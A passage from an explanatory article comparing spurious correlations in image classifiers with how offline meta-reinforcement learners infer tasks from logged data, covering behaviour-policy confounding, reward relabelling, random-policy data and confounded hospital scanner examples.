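| What the learner has to infer | The type of bird | The task, such as where the goal is |
| Core feature | The bird's appearance | How actions lead to rewards and next states |
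| Nuisance feature | The background | The behaviour policy's habits |
| Confounder | How the collection pairs birds with backgrounds | The practice of logging each task with a policy trained for it |
| Neutral test | Backgrounds unrelated to the birds | Context from a policy that acts at random |

The most important difference is that a reinforcement learner can choose its own actions. If the same policy collects data in both versions of the corridor, a move gives no information about the goal, and each reward gives 0.28 bits instead of 0.06. Yuan and Lu describe earlier work that did this during training by running one policy in several tasks and relabelling the steps with each task's rewards. This method requires known reward functions and access to the environments, which the offline setting rules out. Relabelling rewards also isn't enough when the tasks differ in their physics, because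 the next states would have to change too.

Training on random data can also lower returns. When Li and colleagues trained UNICORN on Ant-Dir logs, its return was 81 with logs from random policies and 267 with logs from policies of mixed skill. At test time, random exploration can miss rare rewards, and it would be dangerous for a system that drives a car or treats patients.

A classifier usually can't change how its examples arise. The hospital could break the link between the scanner mark and disease by using the portable scanner on randomly chosen patients, where that is safe. Otherwise, the learner needs examples from hospitals with other policies, or edited examples like those in S-swap.
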